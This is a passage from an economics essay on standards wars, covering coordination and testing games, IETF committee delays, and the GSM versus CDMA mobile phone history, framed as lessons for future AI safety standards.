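# What standards wars in mobile phones, vehicle radio and Wi-Fi predict for AI safety standards

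## Technical standards and why rivals do or do not share them

A technical standard is a published specification that several firms can follow, either by choice or because a law requires it. Standards specify things like the shape of a plug, the format of an email, the strength of a ladder and how a laboratory measures a car's fuel consumption. Some come from committees, some from government rules, and others from standards wars. A standards war is a contest between incompatible specifications for the same use, in which each camp gains if its own design wins.

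Rivals sometimes agree on one standard, sometimes split into camps, and sometimes wait so long that nobody adopts anything. All three have happened in radio, with digital mobile phones, the radios that let cars warn each other of danger, and Wi-Fi. The subject matters in practice again because companies and governments are writing standards for artificial intelligence. Some connect AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often over many steps. Others set out how to report AI incidents or run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Most of what economists know about standards concerns products that have to work together, and it is much less clear that their findings hold for standards meant to make products safe.

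### Three kinds of standard

An electric kettle depends on all three kinds of standard. Its plug fits the wall socket because the makers of both follow the same compatibility standard, which lets products from different makers work together. The cut-out that switches the kettle off when it boils dry meets a safety standard, which sets a minimum level of protection or a required safety practice. The wattage printed on its base can be compared with the wattage on a rival's kettle because both makers followed a measurement standard, an agreed way to test or record something.

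One document can do more than one of these jobs, as when a plug standard specifies both the pins and the insulation. It is still useful to separate the kinds because firms have different motives for complying with each. A buyer will notice within a minute that a kettle has the wrong plug and take it back, but may never notice that it lacks a cut-out, and if it starts a fire the neighbours bear part of the loss. With measurement standards, every maker gains from having some agreed test, but a maker whose product does badly on the proposed test has a reason to argue for a different one.

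### Routes to a standard

Besen and Saloner (1988), in *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services*, describe three routes to a standard. In the first, firms sell rival designs until buyers settle on one, as happened with VHS and Beta video recorders. In the second, firms negotiate in a committee. The committee may belong to a formal standards body such as ISO, which works under published rules, or to a consortium, a group of firms that develops or promotes a standard outside the formal bodies. Committees usually require more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. In the 1980s, for example, an ISO draft needed approval from 75 percent of the national bodies taking part in the relevant committee. The third route is a mandate, a government rule that requires one standard or makes a licence or market access depend on it. European governments partly mandated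 GSM, a digital mobile phone standard, by reserving radio spectrum for it. The routes can overlap, since governments often make a committee's voluntary standard compulsory.

Certification can be added to any technical standard. A conformance test checks one product against a specification, and an interoperability test checks that products from different makers work with each other. A certification mark, such as the Wi-Fi logo, is a trademark that a product may carry only after passing set tests. A mark does not force anyone to comply, and its value depends on how demanding the certifier is. In a 2006 model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, the seller of a technology goes to the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users.

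Besen and Saloner also argue that whether firms agree on a standard depends on how much they gain from having any common standard and how much they care which one it is.

| | Large gain from any common standard | Small gain from any common standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms care little which one** | Coordination: parts for early cars | Public good: weights, measures, time |
| **Firms care a great deal** | Conflict: VHS and Beta | Private good: the dBase language |

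In the coordination case, engineers meet and agree on a sensible standard. In the public-good case, everyone wants a standard but nobody finds it worth writing one, so governments tend to do it. In the conflict case, every firm takes part and bargains hard, because all of them lose if the talks fail. The private-good case usually ends in stalemate. For example, the software company Ashton-Tate, which had a large share of the database market, tried to stop its dBase language from becoming an industry standard because compatible rivals would have taken its customers.

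None of the four cases covers a firm that quietly breaks a standard it wants everyone else to keep. The omission hardly matters for compatibility standards, because a firm that departs from a shared plug mostly hurts itself, but it matters a lot for safety standards, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Three games with two firms

Firm A has built its products around design X and firm B around design Y. Each must now choose one design. A's payoff comes first in the table.

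| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A chooses Y** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

Suppose both firms have settled on X. B would prefer that both use Y, but if it switches alone its payoff drops from 2 to 1, so it stays with X. The same holds for A if both are on Y. Either agreement would therefore hold once made, but the firms may fail to reach one. If they choose at the same moment without talking, and neither is expected to yield more readily than the other, then in equilibrium each chooses its own design three quarters of the time. (At that rate A expects 1.75 from either choice: 4 × ¼ + 1 × ¾ for X, and 2 × ¾ + 1 × ¼ for Y.) They choose different designs in ten cases out of sixteen. Each firm averages 1.75, which is less than the 2 it would get by agreeing to its rival's design.

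Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. In their survey of the field, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) warn that such calculations may be too pessimistic about coordination. Real firms can also watch each other and sign up partners before they commit.

In the second game, each firm chooses whether to run a costly safety test. The third game is the same, except that any firm that skips the test pays a penalty of 2.

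| | No penalty | Penalty of 2 for not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A tests | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Only B tests | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither tests | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

In the column without a penalty, if B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A does better by skipping either way, and so does B, so they end up with 1 each although both would prefer 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A written standard doesn't change these payoffs, so even if both firms signed a promise to test, each would still earn more by breaking it.

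The penalty does change the payoffs. If B tests, A now gets 3 by testing and 2 by skipping; if B skips, A gets 0 by testing and −1 by skipping. Testing is therefore the better choice whatever B does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. When an inspector catches only some of the firms that skip, a firm multiplies the penalty by its chance of being caught, so a penalty of 2 with less than an even chance of detection leaves skipping the better choice. The cost of checking therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. A customer who refuses untested products, or an insurer who charges more for them, can have the same effect as a fine.

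Many real safety decisions look different from the testing game. A firm that would bear all the losses from an accident has its own reason to test. Network security is an intermediate case. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes secure internet protocols that were cheap enough to adopt but gave each adopter almost no benefit until everyone else had adopted them too. Temporary pressure may be enough to establish such a standard, because once everyone uses it, nobody gains by dropping it. In the testing game, firms are always tempted to skip testing, so the penalty has to be permanent.

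### Network effects and the habit of waiting

The first game has only two firms and no customers. Customers make agreement more valuable but also harder to reach because of network effects, which make a product worth more to each user as more people use compatible products. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish direct network effects, such as a telephone becoming more useful when more people have telephones, from indirect ones. Games consoles have indirect effects because studios write more games for a console with more buyers, which makes it more useful to each buyer even if the buyers never meet.

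People join the network they think others will join, so a design that people expect to win tends to win. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled this in 1985 and found that small companies tend to want compatibility, while companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose it, even when it would benefit society as a whole. Compatibility would make the larger companies share the advantage of size with their rivals.

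In the same year Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether network effects can keep an industry on an old standard that every firm wants to leave. Their first answer was no, provided that firms move one after another and know each other's preferences. If all the other firms have switched, the last one will too. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it switches, and so on back to the first firm, which can therefore switch safely. Farrell and Klemperer find this argument convincing for two firms but doubtful for many, because the first firm must trust a long chain of reasoning by others.

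The second answer drops the assumption that firms know each other's preferences. A firm that is very keen on the new standard adopts it at once, hoping the other will follow, while a firm that is only fairly keen waits to see what the other does. If both are only fairly keen, both wait and neither gets the change they wanted, which economists call excess inertia. The opposite problem arises when a keen firm moves and a reluctant one follows rather than be left alone, but loses more than the keen firm gains. Talking helps if the firms want the same thing, but can make matters worse if they don't, since a firm with mild doubts has a reason to exaggerate them.

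An installed base, the equipment and users already committed to one standard, makes that standard harder to replace. The first buyers to consider a new technology may choose the old one because everyone else uses it, and their choice adds to the installed base.

Farrell and Klemperer collect cases in which waiting of this sort seems to have done damage. Inventors had a working fax machine in 1843, but incompatible systems held faxing back until manufacturers agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s. Fast dial-up modems stalled between two equally good designs until the International Telecommunication Union issued a third. AM stereo radio in the United States is perhaps the clearest case. The Federal Communications Commission declined to pick among several comparable systems, radio stations avoided picking one together for fear of antitrust law, and adoption was slow. These are case histories,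 and other factors also held back some of the products, such as the small number of people anyone could have faxed in 1843. They show that splitting can do harm, but not how often it does.

A gateway is hardware or software that lets products built to different standards work together. Besen and Saloner point out that a perfect, free gateway would make a common standard unnecessary. Actual gateways cost money and translate imperfectly. They allow time to learn which design is better, but they also weaken the pressure to agree on one. Large business users of telecommunications told Besen and Saloner that gateways were a poor substitute for a standardised network.

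### Committees against markets

If the danger is that firms will wait, a committee may help them agree on a standard. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared committees with markets in a simple model. In the committee, firms negotiate before making any irreversible choice. In the market, they make such choices without negotiating, and coordinate only if one goes first and the other follows. The committee reached a common standard more often but took longer. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but can also try to lead the market on their own, did better still.

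Committees are slow because each side in a disagreement hopes the other will tire first, which economists model as a war of attrition. In the first game, suppose that each month without a standard reduces each firm's payoff by 0.1, and that either firm can give in at any time. Winning is worth 2 more than giving in, so holding out for another month is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 5 percent chance of giving in during that month. When both firms give in at that rate, the deadlock lasts ten months on average and reduces each firm's payoff by 1. Each firm has an even chance of getting 4 or 2, so its average payoff is 3 before the delay is counted and 2 afterward, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. That is still slightly better than the 1.75 from choosing blind. If the gap between winning and losing widens from 2 to 4, the expected delay doubles to twenty months.

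This suggests that committees will work more slowly when their members have more money at stake. Timothy Simcoe tested this on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open organisation that writes most of the internet's core standards. His *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), a draft of an article published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, follows 2,601 proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003. In those years the IETF changed from a largely academic group into a commercial forum. The share of participants from private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 percent by 2001.

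Complicated technology also takes longer, so delay alone is weak evidence of conflict. Simcoe therefore compared two kinds of document that the IETF publishes through the same process, often from the same working group. The IETF endorses some as standards and publishes others only for information or experiment, which companies have little reason to block. If company participation slows the standards but not the other documents, the likely cause is conflict over who wins. Simcoe measured participation as the share of company addresses on each group's mailing list, which the paper calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

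Standards took an average of 774 days from first draft to final revision, compared with 595 for unendorsed documents. Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to a standard, beyond any change in the unendorsed documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which would add roughly eight months per standard. Comparisons within a single working group gave 5.4 days per point, and a method that allows for authors choosing which track to use gave 12.3, so the rise could account for a delay of five months to a year. The effect was larger for the protocols closest to users' applications, where companies had products at stake. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about another five months, which Simcoe interprets as a sign that such authors have less to offer in a trade.

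Authors sometimes moved a controversial draft from the standards track to the other one, which blurs the comparison and probably makes the estimate too low. Simcoe also measured how long standards took, not how good they were. Some delay is useful because proposals improve while people argue about them, so a slower standard may have been a better one.

The IETF has not sped up since. According to the RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's documents, those in a sample from 2018 took an average of three years and four months, including two years and ten months in the working group. The sample mixes standards with other documents, so this average is not directly comparable to Simcoe's 774 days. McQuistin et al. (2021) studied 8,711 IETF documents and found that recent ones take longer and go through more drafts.

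Committees can choose rules that shorten disputes over standards. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives in, even if the neutral party doesn't know which proposal is better. Choosing a proposal at random at the start is sometimes also better than a war of attrition.

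Official backing does not guarantee that a standard will be adopted. In the 1980s ISO and the international telephone committee wrote a full set of networking standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Bucknall and colleagues recount that the European Community, the national telephone administrations, IBM and the computer maker DEC all endorsed it. The competing protocols, TCP/IP, had working software and a growing base of users in universities. By the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were arranging their own work by email over TCP/IP. Government mandates for OSI faded in both the United States and Europe. TCP/IP's standards were also set by a committee, the IETF, so its success was not a victory of markets over committees. But the IETF required working implementations before it approved anything, and by then TCP/IP's users did not want to switch.

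### Earlier reports on standards history and AI

Several reports have already drawn on older standards for guidance on AI. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) examines those for cybersecurity, environmental management, nuclear energy and vehicles. Cybersecurity standards had reached nearly 160 countries, and firms around the world had spent considerable sums to meet environmental ones. Cihon concluded that international standards bodies could spread safe practices in AI, with treaties, procurement rules and national laws making voluntary standards obligatory. But the report adds that market forces will not be enough where a standard governs fundamental research or other work far from any sale, which in terms of the games means that no customer is close enough to impose the penalty.

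The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, reported in 2023 on workshops that covered finance, worker safety, cybersecurity, sustainable buildings and medical devices. In most of these fields, a regulator, auditor or buyer already checks compliance.

CEIMIA, a Montreal research centre, published the longest of the three, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It covers a European project to define nanomaterials, the European Union's INSPIRE directive on environmental data, telecommunications from the telegraph onwards, and the architecture of the internet. Its four lessons are to keep rules adaptable, to agree on definitions and measurements early, to verify instead of relying on goodwill, and to bring regulators and engineers together. The same team's summary, *Learning from Past Successes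 and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (2025), illustrates early agreement with the telegraph convention of 1865, where delegates from twenty nations settled common rules before incompatible systems were established. INSPIRE illustrates the need for adaptable rules, because it was written in 2007 for static datasets and fitted badly with live sensors.

The lessons are sensible, but they come from cases with different incentives. The telegraph administrations of 1865 were close to the first game, because each wanted its messages to cross the border. The nanomaterials project dealt with measurement. Neither case offers much evidence about a firm that profits by skipping a test its rivals have paid for. The advice to agree early is good in the first game but doesn't help in the second.

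### Five questions to ask of each case

- **Does a firm gain when rivals adopt the same standard?** In all three games a firm is better off if its rival complies, so the answer needs one more step: whether the rival's compliance also makes its own worthwhile. With designs X and Y it does. In the testing game without a penalty, a firm loses 1 by testing whether or not the rival tests.

- **Do patents or an installed base tie firms to different versions?** A standard-essential patent is one that anyone who implements the standard must use, so its owner can collect royalties if the right design wins. Patents and existing customers widen the gap between winning and losing, and a wider gap means a longer fight.

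- **Can anyone compel a choice?** A government can, if it controls a licence or access to the market. A very large buyer sometimes can. The OSI episode is a reminder to ask whether the power existed in practice or just on paper.

- **Can an outsider check compliance cheaply?** Two phones that fail to connect expose the fault for free. A skipped safety test leaves no trace that a customer can see, and someone has to pay to look for one.

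- **Can a gateway make agreement unnecessary?** If a converter lifts the mismatch payoff in the first game from 1 to 3, neither firm will give up its own design for a payoff of 2, and users lose little. Two ways of recording the same thing can also coexist if someone can translate between them, as people do with miles and kilometres. Translation fails when the two methods measure different things, and no converter can supply the result of a test that nobody ran.

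## GSM in Europe and competing phone standards in the United States

In the 1990s European governments had every digital mobile network use one standard, GSM, while the United States let each operator pick its own. GSM's main technical rival was CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm promoted. Both designs let many phones near one mast share a limited band of radio frequencies without interfering with each other.

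### Time slots and codes

GSM lets phones share a radio channel by taking turns. It divides its band into channels 200 kilohertz wide, and each channel carries a repeating cycle of eight time slots, each a little over half a millisecond long. A phone compresses its user's speech, sends it in a burst during its slot, and transmits nothing during the other seven. The cycle repeats more than two hundred times a second, so nobody hears the gaps. Engineers call this time division multiple access, or TDMA. They already understood it well when they designed GSM, according to *Patenting and Voluntary Standards* (Iversen 2001), but nobody had used it in a large commercial network.

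In CDMA (code division multiple access), all the phones transmit at once on the same 1.25-megahertz channel. Each phone multiplies its data by its own code, a rapid sequence of plus ones and minus ones, and the receiver uses the same code to separate that phone's signal from the others. For example, phone A might have the short code +1, +1 and phone B the code +1, −1. A phone transmits its code unchanged to send a 1 and reverses the signs to send a 0. Suppose A sends a 1 while B sends a 0.

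| | First instant | Second instant |
|---|---|---|
| **A transmits** | +1 | +1 |
| **B transmits** | −1 | +1 |
| **The mast receives** | 0 | +2 |

To read A's signal, the mast multiplies what it received by A's code and adds the results, which gives 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2. The answer is positive, so A sent a 1. With B's code the sum is 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −2, so B sent a 0. Real codes are much longer, and signals from moving phones never cancel perfectly, so each phone adds a little noise to everyone else's calls. The network continually adjusts how strongly every phone transmits, because otherwise a phone beside the mast would drown out the distant ones.

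A GSM handset could not use a CDMA network because its radio received a channel less than a sixth as wide as CDMA's and had no circuits for CDMA's codes. The two systems also used different messages to register a phone and set up a call. TDMA, another American standard, used time slots like GSM, but its channels were narrower and its slots repeated on a different cycle, so its phones didn't work on GSM networks either. Gruber and Verboven (2001) point out in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* that a customer who moved to an operator with a different system had to buy a new handset.

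### How Europe agreed on GSM

Travellers in Europe often found that their analogue phones did not work abroad, because countries used different systems and each country usually allowed only one. Britain used TACS, Italy used RTMS, France and Germany each had their own system, and much of the rest of the continent used versions of the Nordic system, NMT.

National industrial policy explains much of this. Dupuis (2007) recalls in *From Concept To Reality* that in 1982 most operators were government-owned monopolies that also acted as regulators and protected their countries' equipment makers. Building a mobile network gave the home supplier a chance to gain experience. The Nordic countries had shared a system from the start, and in 1982 the Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a common digital one at CEPT, the conference of European postal and telephone administrations. CEPT set up a working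 party, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, whose initials became the name of the standard.

The working party spent five years on objectives, architecture and the choice of basic technology, while governments gradually committed to the project. GSMA's *Our history*, a timeline from the mobile operators' association, records a joint development agreement between France and Germany in 1984. In 1986 the heads of state endorsed the project and the European Commission proposed reserving spectrum at 900 megahertz. A directive then required member states to reserve it. The working party settled the basic parameters in February 1987. Later that year ministers from France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom signed a declaration in Bonn that called for a memorandum between operators. The Science Museum holds the British copy, listed as *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*.

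Fifteen operators from 13 countries signed that memorandum in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. They agreed to deploy GSM on the same frequencies and to license the technology by 1 January 1991. According to Ericsson's company history *All agreed*, they also coordinated timetables for buying and commissioning equipment, numbering plans, new services, and principles for tariffs and for settling accounts with each other.

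The purchasing timetable stopped manufacturers and operators from waiting for each other. Manufacturers would not pay to develop handsets and switches without knowing that someone would buy them, and operators could not sensibly plan networks if no manufacturer was making the equipment. Once the operators had all promised to buy on similar dates, suppliers could invest with some confidence.

It also helped that the signatories were mostly not competitors. Each had its own territory, so a French operator lost no customers when a Danish one installed the same system. Manufacturers had the most to lose from an unfavourable design, and the operators were their customers. Agreement was much easier in this setting than in the standards war between VHS and Beta, where the companies choosing the design were competing for the same buyers. The project still had to overcome the national loyalties of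 1982, which is probably why it needed ministers and heads of state as well as engineers.

In 1989 CEPT handed work on GSM to the new European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a formal standards body in which both manufacturers and operators took part. ETSI admitted companies headquartered outside Europe, including Motorola. However, *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes a system that weights votes by European turnover and requires 71 percent for agreement, which favours firms that already sell a lot in Europe.

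The finished specifications ran to about 10,000 pages. Iversen writes that the committees deliberately made them more detailed than necessary, so that networks in different countries would start up with fewer unexpected problems and newcomers could build equipment from the documents. According to Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones*, ETSI froze the first phase in 1990, the Finnish operator Radiolinja began commercial service in January 1992, and 13 networks were operating by the end of that year. By the end of 1993, GSM had more than a million users in Europe.

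Countries outside Europe then adopted GSM too. Funk and Methe (2001), in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion*, argue that when a large region chooses one standard, everyone immediately raises their forecast of how many people will use it, which leads other governments to choose it too. GSM had only a million users in 1993, but countries across Europe had already committed to it, so more users were expected.

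### Motorola and the royalty-free clause

The memorandum's second promise, about patents, did not hold. The operators meant to put the same terms into all their equipment contracts. Suppliers would have to license every patent essential to GSM royalty-free within the CEPT countries, and on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms" everywhere else. Such terms were normal for state monopolies, which had always written their own specifications and left the national supplier to sort out any patents. The European suppliers thought the terms unfair but at first seemed unwilling to fight them.

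Motorola refused the operators' terms in 1988 and asked for separate contracts with individual companies instead. It claimed to own between two dozen and 30 essential patents, about three times as many as its nearest rival, and regarded royalties as an important source of income. Because it had little market share in Europe, it stood to gain less than the European firms from a large GSM market. The operators feared that Motorola would hold the whole system to ransom. Motorola replied that the operators, who together made up the entire market, were using CEPT as a cartel.

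The mandate made a patent dispute more dangerous. Firms can sell something else if a voluntary standard infringes someone's patent, but European law required GSM in the reserved band, so a company that could not get a licence could not sell network equipment for that band. Reserving the spectrum therefore raised the value of every patent on the design.

The memorandum's two promises also differed in how much incentive there was to keep them. An operator that broke the promise to deploy GSM would have ended up with expensive equipment and customers whose phones didn't work abroad. This resembles the game in which both firms have settled on design X and neither gains by leaving. A patent owner that broke the promise of free licences would have collected royalties while using everyone else's inventions for nothing, which is closer to the game in which each firm gains by skipping the test. The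 operators could penalise Motorola by refusing to buy from it, but they would still have needed licences for its patents.

No general settlement followed. Temple (2007), in *The Commercial Strategy*, says that the memorandum was meant to give French, German and other companies equal patent terms but did not entirely succeed. Iversen concludes that the companies' licensing practices did not lead to prohibitive royalties in Europe, and that GSM could bear the cost. Bekkers and West (2006), however, in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, count 140 patents that companies claimed as essential to GSM, and describe these as an important source of revenue for a few participants and a high barrier to later entrants. Both accounts can be right, because a large supplier with patents of its own could trade licences with the others, while a newcomer with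 nothing to trade had to pay each of them.

The episode changed how standards bodies handle patents. *The limits to IPR standardization policies as evidenced by strategic patenting* traces ETSI's later patent policy to the problems with GSM. ETSI asks members to disclose patents that may be essential to a standard, and asks the owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI looks for a way round the patent and may stop work on the standard. In effect, ETSI gave up on free licences and extended to everyone the terms that the memorandum had offered outside Europe. The policy greatly reduces the risk that an owner will refuse to license, but it does not define a fair price, so companies argue about that between themselves or in court.

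### Four standards in the United States

In the analogue era, the United States had a single standard and Europe had several. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved AMPS for the whole United States in the early 1980s, so an American could use an analogue phone from coast to coast, while a European often could not use one across a border. The FCC licensed two operators in each area, the local telephone company and a second operator chosen at first through comparative hearings and later by lottery.

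The FCC did not release more spectrum for mobile phones until 1994. That year it allocated 120 megahertz for what it called personal communications services, divided it into six bands in each region, and let licence holders choose their technology. The first auction ran from December 1994 to March 1995 and covered two large licences in each of 51 major trading areas. Further auctions in 1996 and early 1997 sold smaller licences in 493 local areas. From 1995 the older operators could also convert their analogue spectrum to digital.

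The FCC let operators choose any of the available standards, but it regulated coverage and the number of competitors. Its revised rules, published in June (Federal Register, 1994), required the holder of a 30-megahertz licence to cover a third of the people in its area within five years and two thirds within ten, or forfeit the licence. They also limited how much new spectrum an existing mobile operator could buy where it already had a network, because the FCC feared that such a company would buy licences to keep competitors out.

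Operators in the United States used four standards: GSM, CDMA, the American TDMA standard and iDEN. Qualcomm and, to a lesser extent, some of the large North American suppliers favoured CDMA, while Nokia, Siemens and Ericsson favoured GSM. Gandal and colleagues report that CDMA, TDMA and GSM had nearly equivalent nationwide coverage by 2003. Some operators, such as Sprint, had built their own national networks. Others covered a region and made roaming agreements with companies that used the same technology elsewhere.

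### Why callers could reach each other anyway

An American who bought a CDMA phone could immediately call a friend who had a GSM phone, because the radio standard governs only the link between a phone and its nearest mast. The caller's network converts the call into the form that ordinary telephone exchanges use and passes it to the friend's operator, which converts it again for its own radio system. Fax machines, by contrast, must follow the same standard to exchange documents.

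The telephone network therefore worked unusually well as a gateway, because exchanges had been passing calls between companies for decades. A buyer who picked an unpopular system could still call everyone, so the telephone's direct network effect extended across all the standards. Gandal and colleagues conclude that interconnection, together with good coverage, can substitute for a shared standard in mobile phones, and that compatibility matters mainly where rival networks cover very different areas.

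Competing standards had several drawbacks. A phone could not roam onto an incompatible network, so a regional operator's subscribers could roam only where other companies had chosen the same system. Making four kinds of equipment meant shorter production runs for each, and a customer who changed operator might have to replace a working handset. These drawbacks did not build up in a way that drove any design out of the market. Gruber and Verboven examined the countries that had allowed systems to compete and found that by 1997 no system had taken the whole market in any of them.

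### What the studies found on adoption and price

Many observers in the late 1990s concluded that Europe had won. Europeans had taken up digital phones sooner, and roaming worked better there. Economists then tried to measure how much of the difference came from standards policy.

Gruber and Verboven assembled annual data for 140 countries from 1981 to 1997, covering 94 percent of the world's population. They assumed that adoption follows an S-shaped curve in each country. In such a curve, the logarithm of the ratio of people who have a phone to potential users who don't yet have one rises in a straight line:

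log (adopters ÷ remaining potential adopters) = a + b × time

They then estimated how much the slope b changed when a country had two or more competing systems, controlling for income, the fixed telephone network and the number of operators.

For analogue phones, competing systems reduced the slope by 0.06 to 0.07 a year in the more detailed estimates. A reduction of 0.065 makes the ratio of adopters to remaining potential adopters about 28 percent lower after five years than it would have been. The finding is fairly solid, though one of the four basic versions of the model, which lets countries that start behind stay partly behind, shows no effect.

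The digital result is much weaker. The same estimates give a reduction of about 0.08 to 0.13 a year, which would be large, but the standard error is about 0.15, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe slowdown to a moderate gain. Only eight of the 87 countries with digital phones had competing systems, accounting for roughly 15 of the study's 1,050 yearly observations. In a 2000 version of the paper, Gruber and Verboven read the evidence as showing no significant benefit from a single digital standard, and suggested that competition between systems had produced better technology, which made up for the lost network effects. In the 2001 version, they say that a single standard seems to help but that it is too early to be sure. Competition between digital operators had a clearer effect, raising the slope by 0.12 to 0.18 a year in the basic estimates, whichever standard the operators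 used.

Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, had a longer run of digital data. They followed 32 industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000 and had enough information on 25 of them for the main estimates. They looked separately at when digital service began, how fast people adopted it, and how much it cost, measured as the monthly price of 120 minutes of peak-time calls. Nokia, which favoured GSM, paid for part of the research.

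Countries that mandated one standard launched digital service earlier. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a mandate multiplied the chance of a launch in any given year by between 4 and 27, depending on which other variables are in the equation. The estimates come from about 60 observations and vary so widely that they support the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size.

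Koski and Kretschmer's result on the speed of adoption depends on a statistical correction. A country has adoption figures only after it has launched service, and the first countries to launch tend to be those where operators expect the best business, so comparing only countries with service could mislead. To correct for this, they estimated each country's chance of having launched and added a term for it to the adoption equation. The effect of a single standard on adoption is positive and statistically significant with that term, but not significant without it. The reasoning behind the correction is sound, but they did not adjust the standard errors for the extra step, so the result is less certain than it looks.

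They found that operators competed less aggressively on price when all of them used the same standard. A plausible explanation is that where standards compete, a customer who has bought a handset for one system is expensive for a rival to win over, so operators cut prices early to sign people up. But the estimated size of the effect is not believable. An increase of about 12.5 in the logarithm of price would make calls more than 200,000 times as expensive. The equations also include a separate constant for each country, which is very difficult to distinguish from the effect of a national policy that hardly changes over the period. Their estimate that having more than one operator lowered prices by roughly 30 to 35 percent is much more credible. A government that mandates one standard can still license several operators, as most European countries eventually did.

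Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2001) got a different result on adoption in *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks*, a preliminary draft that covers 25 developed countries from 1994 to 1999. They found that countries with several digital standards had, if anything, slightly more subscribers once they allowed for price, income and population, but the estimate was on the border of statistical significance. They omitted it from their 2003 article and left the question for future research.

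### Billing and late licences

Differences in billing also make these comparisons hard to interpret. In most countries the caller pays for a call to a mobile phone. In the United States and Canada, and in Mexico until 1999, the phone's owner paid to receive calls as well. That gives people a reason to keep the phone switched off and to be careful about who has the number, which makes it less worth owning. Koski and Kretschmer found that this form of billing was associated with slower adoption. But it existed in only three of the countries they studied, and those three had also left the choice of standard to the market. With so few cases, no statistical method can separate the effect of billing on North America's slow start from the effect of competing standards.

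Europe also issued its licences earlier than the United States. By the time the FCC finished its first auction, Finland's first digital network had been open for more than three years and every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator. Gruber and Verboven found that late licensing holds a country back for many years, and they cite an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that delays in licensing analogue phones cost the American economy 100 billion dollars. In a draft paper, Gandal and colleagues attribute Europe's early lead to its earlier start.

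The standard probably deserves some credit for that early start. The memorandum gave operators a common timetable, and manufacturers had equipment ready because they could count on the orders. In the United States, the FCC had released no new spectrum before 1994, and an operator without a licence could not have launched under any policy on standards. A mandate for GSM in 1994 would have come too late to close the gap.

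### The case for each policy

In its favour, the European policy replaced protected national systems with one market, and did so before digital networks had created a new installed base to defend. Consumers got phones that worked abroad, and manufacturers got long production runs. There is reasonably good evidence that a common standard made service start earlier. The evidence that it also sped up adoption after launch is good for analogue phones but limited for digital ones.

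The argument for the American policy is that regulators could not have known early on how well CDMA would work. The working party fixed GSM's basic parameters in February 1987, and Qualcomm first demonstrated its CDMA system in public in 1989. If GSM had been mandated worldwide in 1987, no operators could have tried CDMA. It succeeded despite GSM's head start, offered more and better data services than GSM networks did at the time, and later became the technical basis for both of the main third-generation standards. Gandal and colleagues compare this with high-definition television, where Japan and Europe each committed early to a system and the United States let designs compete for a while before choosing. They say most people regard the American result as better.

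*Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, presents a theoretical model of this choice. Buyers arrive one at a time and pick one of two standards, weighing their own taste against the number of people already using each. Most buyers would prefer one of the two if they ignored everyone else, but the government doesn't know which. Once one standard gets far enough ahead, every later buyer chooses it, whether or not it is the better one.

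A government that cares only about present users should back the leader at once, because most of the benefit from compatibility lies with the leader. One that cares only about future users should wait until the leader is about to win for good, then give the trailing standard enough support to halve the lead. If the leader really is better, this does little harm because it will most likely win anyway, and if it was merely lucky, buyers get another chance to find that out. For governments in between, Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that favouring neither standard may be best.

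They apply this to mobile phones and conclude that either one of the two authorities made a mistake or the two gave different weight to early users. By 2007, when they wrote, the gap had mostly closed. Adoption was at similar levels in the United States and Europe, and roaming was almost seamless in both. The model leaves out interconnection, though, which matters for the American case. Because the FCC waited, Americans went without some roaming and some cheap handsets for a few years, but they could still call anyone. If customers of different operators had been unable to call each other, the FCC would have had a much harder time defending its decision to wait.

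## How the two mobile phone families merged into one standard

By the late 1990s operators had invested heavily in both GSM and CDMA, and engineers were designing a third generation of mobile phones (3G), which would add fast data to voice calls. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, had been planning a worldwide mobile system since 1985. European and Japanese companies in particular hoped for one radio design that used the same frequencies everywhere. The ITU instead approved several incompatible designs. The two phone families merged only in the fourth generation, when operators on both sides chose the LTE standard.

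### Two versions of CDMA

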